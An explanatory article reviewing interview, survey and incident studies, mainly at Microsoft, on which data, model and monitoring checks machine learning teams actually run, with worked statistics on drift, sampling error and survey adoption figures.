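# Which machine learning tests teams actually use: what interviews and surveys have found

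## The checks teams can run and how researchers find out whether they do

Machine learning is a way of building software in which an algorithm derives a program's behaviour from example data, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. The result is called a model. Engineers have devised many tests to find problems in models and the data that feeds them. A check is any test of data, a model or a pipeline (the chain of programs that turns raw data into predictions) that can pass, fail or raise an alert.

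Teams can find plenty of advice on which checks to run. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), for example, lists 28 tests drawn from experience at Google, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Such lists don't show which tests teams use. Since the late 2010s, software engineering researchers have been asking teams which checks they run, skip and switch off.

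### One model and its checks

Suppose an online shop wants to warn customers whose parcels will probably arrive late. Its records list each past order's warehouse, carrier, distance, weight, dispatch time, promised date and actual arrival date. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model that estimates how likely each new order is to be late, and the shop's website shows a warning when that probability passes 50 percent. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme from Microsoft to divide such work into nine stages: setting requirements, collecting data, cleaning it, labelling it, preparing the model's inputs, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Teams can run checks at almost every stage.

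The earliest checks apply when raw records arrive. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) gives the reason for starting there: errors in the input data can cancel any gain from better training. A schema check confirms that the expected columns, types and permitted values are present. For the shop's orders, this means that each order has a carrier, the carrier is one of the five that the shop employs, and the weight is a number. A range check adds limits, such as a weight above zero and below 40 kilograms. If one carrier's system begins to report grams, a two-kilogram parcel appears as 2,000, which passes a type check because it is still a number but fails the range check. Breck and colleagues advise teams to draft the schema from statistics of the training data and then correct it using their knowledge of the subject. TensorFlow Data Validation,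 a tool built around Google's TensorFlow library, can produce the draft automatically, though any error already in the data may then end up among the permitted values.

In December the shop sends far more parcels from its northern warehouse than it did in November. The schema check passes because every value is permitted, but the mix of orders no longer resembles the training data. A drift check, a data check that compares the distribution of new data with that of earlier data, would raise an alert. Someone has to decide how large a difference should trigger it. If the model is as accurate for northern parcels as for southern ones, the shift is harmless and the alert is a false alarm. A team that compares hundreds of columns every day will often get false alarms, even if each comparison seldom errs.

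Code then turns the raw records into features, the model's input values, such as the number of hours between dispatch and promised delivery. Engineers can test this code like any other software. For a parcel that leaves at nine on Monday morning and is promised by five on Tuesday afternoon, the function must return 32. Breck and colleagues warn that bugs in feature code can become almost impossible to detect later, especially when they affect both training and test data. A time-zone mistake that adds an hour to every order would affect both. A related fault, training-serving skew, occurs when the shop uses one program to compute a feature from archived orders for training and another to compute it from live orders, and the two produce different values. To check for it, engineers log a sample of live orders and compare the two values for each order, which should be identical.

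Teams evaluate a model on held-out data, which here means past orders not used in training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that match what happened, but it means little without a baseline. If one parcel in ten arrives late, a program that predicts "on time" for every order is 90 percent accurate but identifies no late parcels. Kästner (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, recommends splitting such data by date, with earlier records used for training and later ones for testing. If a snowstorm delays several hundred parcels on one day in January, a random split puts some of them in the training data. The model can then learn that parcels from that day were late, which helps it predict the rest in a way that won't be possible in daily use. Kästner also warns against reusing the same test data after each round of changes, because the team gradually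 fits its model to that data and the score overstates how well the model will perform.

A model can do well on average but badly on a particular subgroup, so teams may also evaluate it on subgroups, which engineers call slices, such as parcels to islands or parcels from one carrier. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose overall accuracy improves by 1 percent while its accuracy for one country drops by 50 percent. They suggest releasing a model only if its error in each important subgroup is within a set limit, for instance 5 percent, and the change in that error since the previous version is within a second limit.

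A team reruns a regression test after every change to confirm that what worked before still works. For the feature code, the team can rerun the 32-hour test. For the model, the team scores each new version and its predecessor on the same orders and blocks the release if the score falls too far. A tight limit on the drop between versions catches sudden declines but can miss a slow one made of small steps, so Breck and colleagues add a looser limit on the score itself.

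Teams may release a model that passes its tests to a few users first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running reliable services, describes this as testing each change on a small portion of traffic. The shop might use the new model for 2 percent of orders for a week and raise the share if nothing breaks. A trial like this can expose faults that tests on old data miss, such as live servers whose software is too old to load the new model.

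Monitoring is the repeated checking of a model's inputs, outputs or performance after full release. The shop can immediately rerun its schema and drift checks on today's orders and count the warnings the model produced. It has to wait until the parcels arrive to measure how accurate those predictions were.

### Why a model has no simple pass or fail

An ordinary function has a specification that states the right output for each input, so a single wrong output is a bug. Kästner argues that a model has no such specification, since people turn to machine learning when they cannot write the rules down. The shop therefore counts needless warnings and missed delays over thousands of orders and decides how many it can tolerate. That decision depends on how serious each mistake is, so a courier of medical samples might well reject a model that suits a bookshop.

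The errors are statistical in the sense that only their rate over many cases is informative. Kästner attributes the difficulty to the missing specification rather than to chance, because most trained models return the same output for the same input. Chance does enter elsewhere, for example when training twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. Openja and colleagues describe how engineers write tests that accept any result within a set tolerance of the expected value.

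Sampling also adds uncertainty. If a model is right on a share p of n independent test orders, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right on 90 percent of 200 orders, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the same model could easily score 88 percent on another 200. With 20,000 orders, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. A team that requires 90 percent accuracy and tests on only 200 orders will reject some sound models and accept some worse ones by chance. The problem is worst for subgroups, because they contain the fewest orders.

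All these scores require ground truth, the correct answer against which a team can judge a model's output. The answer may take time to arrive. This label delay is a few days for parcels, close to zero for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, and possibly years for one that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The answer may also be disputed, as when the carrier's scanner records a delivery at six in the evening but the customer finds the parcel at a neighbour's house the next morning. Sometimes there is no answer. If warehouse staff see a warning and send the parcel by express so that it arrives on time, nobody can find out whether the warning was right. Models that write text are also harder to judge because many different outputs may be acceptable.

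When teams don't know the true outcomes of live cases, they can pay people to label a sample, as Breck and colleagues suggest. They can also test relations between outputs, which Kästner explains in detail. For example, if two orders differ only in distance, the model should not give the longer trip a lower probability of lateness. In symbols, f(x) ≤ f(x′), where f is the model and x′ is order x with a greater distance. The shop can run this test on a million orders without knowing when any of them arrived. A model that assigns every order the same probability would also pass, so the test can catch one kind of error but cannot establish accuracy.

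### Four states of use

The question "Does your team check for drift?" has more than two possible answers. At the shop, the team may never have written the check. An analyst may compare the distributions by hand, perhaps in the week before each retraining. A program may compare them every night and send a message when the difference is too large. Or the program may send those messages to a channel that everyone muted during the Christmas rush. Such muting is a symptom of alert fatigue, in which people ignore or silence alerts because most have proved unimportant.

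Under the scoring rule that Breck and colleagues propose, a team earns nothing for a test it does not run, half a point for running it by hand and circulating the documented result, and a full point for a system that runs it automatically and repeatedly. The nightly drift check with the muted channel would therefore earn the full point.

Studies that merge these states can lead to the wrong remedy. If a check is missing, someone needs time to write it. If an analyst has to remember to run it by hand, automation would help. If the team has silenced it, more automation would only add messages to the muted channel, and the team needs a better threshold or should perhaps delete the check. Researchers who look only at today's code can't tell a check that the team deleted last year from one that never existed.

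### How researchers study use

Interviews and questionnaires are the main ways to gather data in this field, according to *The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019). In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of questions but also follows up on whatever the engineer mentions. These follow-up questions are likely to reveal problems such as a muted alert channel. The researchers then code the transcripts by attaching a short label to each relevant passage, such as "alert muted after false alarms", and grouping the labels into themes. Many stop recruiting at saturation, when further interviews yield no new labels.

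Saturation concerns the range of experiences among people like the interviewees, so engineers in another industry could still describe new ones. It also doesn't show how common each experience is. If 6 of 18 engineers mention muted alerts, that doesn't mean a third of all teams mute theirs, because researchers often find interviewees through personal contacts, and the other 12 may have muted alerts without mentioning it. Interviews can show why a team muted its alerts, who did it, what happened beforehand, and whether anyone noticed.

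Researchers use questionnaires to find out how common each check is. *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017) describes surveys as a tool for analysing opinions, experiences and expectations, so the resulting frequencies reflect what respondents say they do. The wording and answer scales therefore matter a good deal. For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) first interviewed five practitioners to find gaps and redundant questions. Their questionnaire offered four graded answers from "not at all" to "completely", with no neutral option. Where a question might not apply, they added an answer such as "we do not use data labels". Without that option, a team with no labels would have been counted as neglecting labelling practices.

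Adoption, the share of respondents who say their team uses a practice, depends on which answers on such a scale researchers count as use. They can count only "completely", add "mostly", or add "partially" as well, and the same replies will give three different figures. Researchers also can't tell from these answers how a team uses the practice. A team that answers "completely" about a check may run it by hand, or may run it automatically and ignore every alert.

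Survey results also depend on who replies. Serban and colleagues asked their contacts to pass the questionnaire on and also advertised it openly, on Twitter and elsewhere. Nobody knows how many people saw the open invitation, so nobody can calculate the response rate, which is the share of invited people who answer. People also decide for themselves whether to take part, and engineers who care about testing may be more willing to spend time on questions about it. If so, this self-selection would push reported adoption upwards by an unknown amount. Serban and colleagues discarded incomplete replies and those that took under two minutes, which removes careless answers but doesn't correct for the people who never replied.

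A mixed design combines the two methods. Researchers usually start with interviews, to learn which practices exist and what engineers call them, and then run a survey to measure how common each practice is. If no interviewee mentions a practice, the researchers may not think to ask about it in the survey.

Code analysis avoids the errors that arise when people misremember their testing or want to look diligent. Openja and colleagues began with 29,972 repositories on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and took the 500 with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity. They kept projects that contained a working model, at least five test files, a year of activity and a published release, and then only those with tests in Python or C/C++, which left eleven. They drew random samples of test cases from these projects and labelled by hand what each one tested and how.

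Eleven popular public projects may differ greatly from the private code of a bank or a delivery firm. Even a larger sample of repositories would miss some checks. An analyst who compares distributions by hand may leave no test file, and alerts on live data often come from a separate monitoring system outside the repository. A test file also shows only that someone wrote the test, not whether anyone acts when it fails. To learn that, researchers would need records of the alerts and of how people responded, and companies seldom publish either.

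## Microsoft's studies of its own teams, 2019 to 2024

Microsoft employs researchers who study how its own engineers work, and several of their papers deal with machine learning teams. The three main ones date from 2019, 2023 and 2024. The 2019 paper describes teams before the wide use of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose or code. The later two describe engineers who build such models into products.

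*Data Scientists in Software Teams* (2018), by Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, reports an earlier survey at Microsoft. They invited 2,397 employees who analysed data as all or part of their job, or who subscribed to mailing lists on the subject, and 793 replied. Respondents answered two open questions about how they made sure that their input data was correct and how they gained confidence in their results, so the survey shows which checks people mentioned without prompting. Many of the answers describe data checks. Some respondents wrote scripts to confirm that each column had the right type, and others plotted distributions, compared new results with past ones or asked a colleague to review the logic. Some tested the data collection by using the product, noting what they had done and looking for the same actions in the logs.

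One respondent described checking how groups in the data relate to each other, which can reveal problems that a schema check would miss. If 20 percent of customers download a product from one source, but that source accounts for 80 percent of activated licence keys, either the data is wrong or customers are behaving in a way nobody understands.

Kim and colleagues counted how often respondents gave some of these answers. Among those who specialised in reshaping data, 16 percent mentioned comparing results with labels that people had assigned, against 4 percent of everyone else. Actual use was probably higher, because an engineer who used labelled data but wrote only about peer review would not be counted.

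### A workflow and a maturity index

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), by Amershi, Begel and colleagues, draws on 14 interviews and a survey. The researchers first sought interviews with leaders of teams that had long experience of machine learning, such as the Bing search engine, and teams whose product depended on it, such as the Cortana voice assistant. They then followed up further contacts. Most of the 14 held senior posts, and nine were managers. The researchers next sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning, and 551 replied. The paper gives the response rate as 13.6 percent, but these figures give 13.1 percent. Only 21 percent of respondents were managers, which partly offset the high share of managers in the interviews, but people join such mailing lists because the subject interests them.

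The nine-stage workflow that Openja and colleagues later borrowed comes from this paper. Amershi and colleagues stress that teams repeat stages. Teams can return to any earlier stage after evaluation or monitoring, and they often go back from training to preparing the model's inputs. If the online shop finds that its December orders differ from its training data, it may have to collect, clean and label new orders, then retrain and evaluate the model again. An analyst has to repeat any manual checks in each round.

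To measure how well-established a team's practices were, the researchers asked each respondent about the two stages that took up most of their time. For each stage, respondents rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that the team has goals for the activity, does it consistently, has largely documented it, does it mostly automatically, measures how effective it is, and continuously improves it. The maturity index for a stage is the average of the six ratings:

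M = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Respondents also rated the effectiveness of their team's practices at that stage from 1 to 5. Amershi and colleagues compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.76, depending on the stage. They took this as support for the index, but the test is weak because the same person supplied both ratings, one straight after the other. Anyone with a generally high opinion of their team would have scored it well on both. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure to compare with.

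The index also combines aspects of a team's work that matter separately for testing. For example, a team that rates its monitoring 5, 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4 on the six statements has the same index, 3, as a team that rates its own 3, 3, 2, 5, 2 and 3. The fourth rating is for automation, so the first team monitors by hand and the second does it automatically.

The study did not measure adoption of individual checks. The questionnaire, which Microsoft Research's *Software Engineering and AI* reproduces in full, does not ask whether a team runs a schema check, a drift check or a regression test. It defines monitoring as the analysis of information about a model after deployment, including changes in performance and customer feedback, so a team that regularly reads customer complaints could truthfully agree that it monitors consistently. Respondents could describe their practices in text boxes, but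 an adoption rate can't be calculated from these answers because respondents chose what to mention.

### What experienced engineers found difficult

The researchers also asked an open question about challenges and sorted the answers into categories. They divided 308 respondents into three roughly equal groups by years of experience with AI, and ranked the categories by how often each group mentioned them. The table shows the ranks for six of the categories, with 1 as the most frequent.

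| Challenge | Low experience | Medium experience | High experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| End-to-end pipeline support | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data ranks first at every level of experience, tied with education in the least experienced group. The category that includes model evaluation ranks 15th in the least experienced group and 4th in the most experienced, which mentioned it nearly four times as often. Amershi and colleagues think this is because experienced engineers get the harder tasks. Another possibility is that evaluation looks easy until a model has been in use long enough to need replacing.

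The rise is weaker evidence about testing than it might seem. The category combines evaluation with deployment and with updating models, so nobody can tell how many of the answers concerned tests. Amershi and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the chance of mentioning a challenge while holding the other factors constant. They found five statistically significant relationships with experience or education, none involving model evaluation. With only about a hundred people in each group, a handful of answers can considerably change the rank of a category that few newcomers mentioned.

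The interviews and free-text answers give more detail about the checks. Some teams assembled test sets to capture what a model should do and ran them automatically. One respondent's team also had a person examine the errors whenever results in a category were poor, to find the source of the problem. Other teams released several changes together to a trial group of users and compared them on a scorecard with multiple measures. Amershi and colleagues present these as good practices but do not count how many teams followed them.

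They also report that datasets rarely come with an explicit description of their columns, and that the columns can change many times a day. A schema check written in the morning could therefore raise a false alarm by the afternoon unless someone updates it. An engineer working alone can remember what changed and when, but this becomes hard as a project grows.

Regression tests have a different weakness when a product contains several models. Each model adapts to the outputs of the others, so an improvement in one can make the whole product worse. A team that tests only its own model would see that model's score go up and release the change.

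### Engineers new to machine learning

By 2023 many of the people who had to test models had never trained one. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023), Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products. Fourteen worked at Microsoft, and the other twelve came from a range of companies through a recruiting website. The researchers excluded people with extensive machine learning experience because they wanted to hear from ordinary software engineers. The paper reports the two groups together, so a quoted engineer may not work at Microsoft.

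These engineers naturally started with unit tests, which run a small piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. An assistant may word its answer differently each time, so such a test can fail even when the answer is fine. One engineer's team dealt with this by running every test ten times and passing it if seven of the runs succeeded. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the whole test passes is

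P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9 and 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. For an assistant that gives an acceptable answer 90 percent of the time, this is 98.7 percent. In a suite of 200 tests, single runs would produce about 20 failures by chance, and the ten-run rule would produce two or three. The rule is lenient with bad assistants, though: one that succeeds only half the time still passes 17 percent of its tests. It also needs ten times as many calls to the model.

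Other engineers kept spreadsheets with hundreds of example inputs, each with several acceptable outputs. Whenever they changed the model or the prompt (the written instructions the product sends to the model), they had to update the examples by hand. Some avoided this work by testing the form of an output instead of its content, for example whether code had been cut off. Such a test needs no ground truth, but it does not check whether the code does what the user wanted.

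The engineers wanted a benchmark to compare one version of an assistant with another. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with an agreed way to score the outputs. None existed for their products, so each team had to build its own. One team paid outside workers to label about 10,000 responses, a job an engineer on the team called "mind numbingly boring". The team then had to find out whether it could afford more.

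Running a benchmark also costs money. Another engineer estimated one or two cents per test. At that price, running 500 tests ten times each would cost 50 to 100 dollars, and repeating them after each of 20 changes a day would cost 1,000 to 2,000 dollars daily. One engineer who tried to automate such tests was told to stop because of the cost, and then ran a small set by hand after large changes. Another had to suspend all testing, even by hand, because it slowed down the live service for customers.

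The engineers in both cases had working checks. They stopped because the checks used up money or computing capacity that the company wanted for something else, not because of false alarms. For a third engineer, by contrast, a compliance review required an automated benchmark to show that the product's content filter caught several categories of harmful text, each with hundreds of subcategories. The engineer's team gave the benchmark the highest priority because it could not release the product without it.

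After release, the engineers could see which of the assistant's functions people used but, for privacy reasons, not what people had asked or what the assistant had replied. One engineer said the team knew that the assistant's "explain" function was the most popular, but not what users wanted explained.

Parnin and colleagues warn of the usual weaknesses of interviews, but people have little reason to invent a story in which they stopped testing.

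### Practices counted in 2024

The third study, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 26 Microsoft employees about features built on language models, then surveyed a much larger group to quantify the practices they described. Because the company had no list of people who worked on such features, the researchers emailed 12,878 employees who had contributed to any repository containing language model code. They received 332 replies, a response rate under 3 percent, and 182 of these concerned language models. Many of the people they emailed had probably never worked on such a feature, so the response rate among those who had is unknown.

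For each practice, respondents could answer that they had tried it and would recommend it, had tried it and found it somewhat useful, had tried it and not found it useful, or would like to try it. Nahar and colleagues count the first three answers as "adopted" and the first two as "satisfied". The table gives the results for eleven of the practices, as percentages of respondents.

| Practice | Adopted | Satisfied | Not useful |
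|---|---|---|---|
| Tests beyond unit tests, including reliability | 61.0 | 60.3 | 0.7 |
| New measures of live use | 58.1 | 57.4 | 0.7 |
| Custom metrics, developed with experts | 57.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 |
| Subjective and objective metrics combined | 54.4 | 53.7 | 0.7 |
| LLM judge | 50.6 | 47.3 | 3.3 |
| Guardrails | 44.2 | 41.3 | 2.9 |
| Tests that accept a range of outputs | 43.3 | 42.6 | 0.7 |
| End-to-end test automation | 38.2 | 37.6 | 0.6 |
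| A/B tests | 36.7 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| Automatic alerts | 36.4 | 34.2 | 2.2 |
| Scheduled automatic evaluation | 29.6 | 28.9 | 0.7 |

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Guardrails are rules and filters that block unsuitable inputs or outputs. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. The researchers did not ask about canary releases in the survey because every team they interviewed already used them, so the table does not include them. At Microsoft, a new feature goes first to employees and then to larger and larger groups.

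With 182 respondents, a figure near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so small differences in the table, including the order of the top four practices, could easily be due to chance. The gap between custom metrics (57 percent) and scheduled evaluation (29.6 percent) is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Scheduled evaluation is the closest check in the table to an automatic regression test, and it has the lowest figure. Software engineers are used to automatically rerunning their tests after every code change, but Nahar and colleagues found that they did not necessarily set up anything similar for changes to a model or prompt. One interviewee, whose team had not yet built such a check, had seen other teams' dashboards with tests that ran every hour or so and had asked them how to get the same.

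Differing expectations of benchmarks were another obstacle. One data scientist said that engineers often treated a benchmark like a set of unit tests and thought every item had to pass. To the data scientist, 63 failures could be acceptable because they showed the model's limits.

The interviews also help explain the figures for LLM judges. Teams liked the judges because they saved work in assessing qualities such as fluency, which no simple program can measure. But interviewees called them "flaky", because a judge might give different verdicts on similar answers. Several teams therefore used the judge for a first pass and had people review its verdicts. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using a judge where an exact test would have been better, for example to check whether generated code was syntactically correct, which a compiler or parser can check reliably.

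After release, privacy rules kept Microsoft's product teams from reading customers' conversations, a difficulty Parnin and colleagues also described. Few users clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so many teams tracked whether people noticed a feature, tried it and kept the result. Of the respondents, 24.8 percent had tried having an LLM judge score live conversations and pass on only its assessment. One team checked its judge by showing users the score and asking whether they agreed. The team then received the judge's score and the user's without the conversation, and a large gap between them suggested a problem with the prompt.

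### What the percentages count

The first column of the table counts respondents as having "adopted" a practice even if they tried it only briefly, such as someone who used an LLM judge for one afternoon and never again. The figures are therefore closer to the share of respondents who had ever tried a practice than to the share who were using it. They also do not separate the states of use described earlier.

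The survey percentages are also shares of respondents, not teams. Nine of the twelve product teams in the study used an LLM judge somewhere, while only 50.6 percent of survey respondents had tried one. These figures are compatible because a product team counts if any group within it uses a judge, and several respondents may belong to the same team. The safety figure is even harder to interpret, because an internal Microsoft safety board must approve every language model feature before release, yet only 55.9 percent of respondents reported safety evaluation. Some may have worked on features that were not ready for release, and others may have left the evaluation to a colleague.

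Nahar and colleagues also report how many respondents had particular problems. The best-known figure, 76.6 percent, accompanies the statement that manual testing is common but laborious and inefficient. In their discussion, they describe it as the share of respondents who mentioned spending manual effort. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, restate it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, which the survey did not measure. Engineers who do some testing by hand could spend a tenth of their effort on it, or nearly all.

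The same paper reports that only 36.3 percent of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original, 36.3 percent is the share of respondents who agreed that many teams lack such mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently. The restatement reverses the finding and makes Microsoft's teams look much worse than their replies suggest. The original figure also doesn't show that the remaining 63.7 percent had proper mechanisms, because people who did not agree with the complaint may have been neutral or unsure.

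Of the respondents, 65.6 percent agreed that evaluations using language models are unreliable and often need several attempts before anyone can tell a real fault from a chance failure. Only 50.6 percent had tried an LLM judge, so some of those who agreed were probably going by reputation or took the statement to include any test of a language model. Since 47.3 percent found LLM judges useful, at least 12.9 percent must have held both opinions if the same people answered both questions. This fits the interviews, in which teams kept the judge and had people review its verdicts.

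The amount of manual work does not seem to be unique to Microsoft or to 2024. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed AI agents across 26 fields, found that 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation.

### Why almost nobody called a practice useless

No practice in the table has more than 3.3 percent of respondents in the "not useful" column. At most 182 people answered, so 0.7 percent must be one person and 3.3 percent five or six. Taken at face value, these low percentages mean almost everything Microsoft's teams tried was worth trying. Nahar and colleagues write that wide use and frequent recommendations suggest the practices are effective, but that they did not test this.

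The list is biased towards practices that succeeded. The researchers compiled it from interviews with people who described what their teams were doing, and looked especially for practices that were spreading. A method that ten teams tried in 2023 and dropped within a month would have had little chance of reaching the questionnaire, so respondents were rating practices that had survived. Several of these are also worded so broadly that few engineers would reject them, such as working out suitable metrics with the help of experts.

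The answer options had a similar effect, because two of the three answers for people who had tried a practice were favourable and none was "we stopped using it". An engineer might set up automatic alerts, catch one real fault, receive forty false alarms and mute the channel. The most accurate answer available would probably be "somewhat useful", and the engineer would count as a satisfied adopter.

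Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that reflect well on oneself, may also have influenced the responses. Nahar and colleagues list it among the risks of their study. Employees were telling researchers, some from their own company, about practices that colleagues had recommended. Engineers who had spent weeks building an evaluation may also have been reluctant to call it a waste of time.

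The practices may have been useful. Engineers tend to choose methods they expect to help, so a team that expects little from A/B tests, perhaps because it has too few users, will not run them. Satisfaction would then be high among those who try a practice, but this would not show that the practice would help everyone else. The survey cannot distinguish this explanation from the others.

Among people who had tried them, about 6 percent found automatic alerts not useful, and between 6 and 7 percent said the same of LLM judges and guardrails. The share was below 4 percent for the other practices in the table. All three run without a person present to make the judgement, so false alarms could explain the higher shares. One interviewee described a guardrail so sensitive that it blocked harmless requests, which a frequent user then complained about online. But each of the three percentages represents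 six people at most, so the evidence for a pattern is weak.

### Records of alerts

Microsoft's more recent surveys of its developers have mainly covered how they use AI in their own work. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) is based on a July 2025 survey of 860 developers about where they did and did not want AI's help. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) analyses 331 answers from August 2026 about what AI lets developers do that they could not do before. Neither was designed to count the checks that teams run on models.

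The company's records of failures are more useful for studying checks. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in the Microsoft services that supply language models to customers and to the company's own products. An incident is a problem that an automatic monitor or a person has reported. The study covered hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, the period in which Parnin and colleagues did their interviews, and compared them with an equal number from other cloud services.

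People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other services. False alarms made up 11.0 percent of the incidents that monitors reported in the AI services, compared with 3.8 percent in other services.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of recall, the share of real faults that raise an alert. In the AI services, monitors reported 61.7 percent of incidents, or 54.9 percent after removing false alarms. People reported the other 38.3 percent, and 6.6 percent of those reports were false alarms, which leaves 35.8 percent. Monitors therefore caught about 61 percent of the real incidents (54.9 out of 90.7). The same calculation gives about 86 percent for the other services. Both estimates are probably too high, because the records leave out faults that nobody reported.

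Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how new the AI services were. Almost half (45.9 percent) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. The AI services also had less variety in their monitors, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for the other services. The gap may well have narrowed since early 2024 as the AI services matured.

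Most of these monitors did not check the model. The paper's example raises an alert when more than 4 percent of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would detect a server that does not respond, but it would count a fluent wrong answer as a successful call. Chen and colleagues studied a set of severe incidents in more detail and found that 14.5 percent involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a content filter that had stopped working properly, and that users were often the ones who noticed.

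## Interviews with engineers who keep models running

The Microsoft surveys show which practices people had tried, but little about what they did when a check raised an alert. Interviews with engineers who look after released models give more detail. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 machine learning engineers about how they evaluate, release and monitor models. The engineers worked in areas such as driverless cars, advertising, banking, cybersecurity and retail, at companies with fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 employees. The journal version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), reports the same 18 interviews with some added detail, so the two papers count as one study.

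The interviews took place during the 2021–2022 academic year and lasted 45 to 75 minutes each. The researchers began with their professional contacts, which skewed the group towards large companies in the western United States. They then posted open invitations on Twitter and in online communities, and looked for people at smaller companies. Even so, 12 of the 18 interviewees worked in the western United States and only two worked outside the country. All had at least five years' experience and were responsible for a model in use, so the study leaves out newcomers and teams whose models never reached users.

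Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) used similar methods for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* but reached different people. Like Shankar's team, they posted invitations in online communities. They also wrote to 44 frequent contributors to question-and-answer sites, but neither approach got a reply. Of the 42 people they interviewed, 27 came from a search of GitHub profiles and 14 worked for the researchers' industrial partner. Neither study interviewed a random sample of the profession, so counts such as nine of Shankar's 18 engineers are not adoption rates.

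### The checks they ran

Nine of the engineers described continuous checks on a model's inputs and outputs. One, at a small language-processing company, ran schema checks. Another, who worked on driverless cars, set bounds on the values in each column. A third, in cloud computing, tracked completeness (the share of values that are not missing). These checks ran automatically in the pipeline and needed only basic knowledge of the data. An engineer at a website-building company gave the example of a dataset that should cover 50 states but contains only 40.

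Ten engineers released new models in stages, usually with one to four stages before full release. Some used a shadow stage, in which the new model makes predictions on live data but users don't see them. The online shop could have a new model estimate each order's chance of being late while its website still showed the old model's warnings, then compare both models' predictions with the actual arrivals. This poses no risk to customers, but it doesn't show how they would react to the new model's warnings. A shadow stage also can't fully test a recommender system, which suggests products or videos, because users can't click on suggestions they don't see.

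Staged releases also take time. A manager in advertising said that trying out one new input to a model took more than three months from start to finish. Although retraining was automatic, engineers themselves looked at the results before moving a model to the next stage.

Ten engineers kept changing the data they used to evaluate their models. At the language-processing company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected more examples like the failures for later tests. A manager in banking grouped examples by how badly the model did on them and built a separate test set for each weak group.

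Changing the tests this often made it harder to keep them consistent. Seven engineers remembered faults caused by colleagues evaluating models in different ways. At a retail company, everyone working on one model had their own altered copy of the main evaluation notebook, a document in which programmers run code in small pieces and see each result underneath. The company then introduced standard evaluation scripts. A driverless-car company went further and queued all changes for the same evaluation, because it preferred slow releases to bad ones.

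The engineers had less faith in two other checks. One was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes live. Four engineers felt it was not very useful and did it mainly because it is standard practice in software engineering. One of the four thought reviewers might catch minor errors but that the effort wasn't worth it.

Two engineers were disappointed by monitoring services whose workings they could not see. One, who worked in finance, said the statistics helped explain a drop in performance afterwards but probably could not prevent one. The engineer kept the statistics partly as protection in case someone asked what had gone wrong.

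### Hard errors, soft errors and drift

Shankar and colleagues place data errors on a scale from hard to soft to drift. A hard error, such as swapped columns or a negative customer age, breaks an obvious rule and leads to clearly bad predictions. A soft error, such as a few missing values in a record, still allows a reasonable prediction, so it is harder to notice. Drift occurs when live data gradually diverges from the training data, even though each record may be correct.

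These errors need different responses, and the engineers often found it hard to choose the right one. If a parcel's weight arrives as a negative number, the shop can reject the record and use a fallback, such as an older model or a simple rule. If only the depot code is missing, the main model would probably still do better than the fallback, so the team should use its prediction and investigate the missing code later. If customers gradually order heavier goods, there is no faulty record to reject, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent orders.

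The wrong response to a data error can do harm. If a team retrains its model after a hard error, the new model learns from the corrupted records. If it rejects every record with a soft error, the less accurate fallback makes more of the predictions. A team that tolerates soft errors can also forget them. One engineer's model had an input in which half the fields were empty for a "long time".

Schema checks and bounds catch many hard errors. For soft errors and drift, the engineers measured the distance between the distributions of earlier and current data. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

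D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of current records with the value x, Q(x) is the share of earlier records with that value, and the sum runs over all values. The divergence D is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the northern warehouse's share of the shop's parcels rises from 50 to 60 percent, D is about 0.02, and if it rises to 80 percent instead, D is about 0.19.

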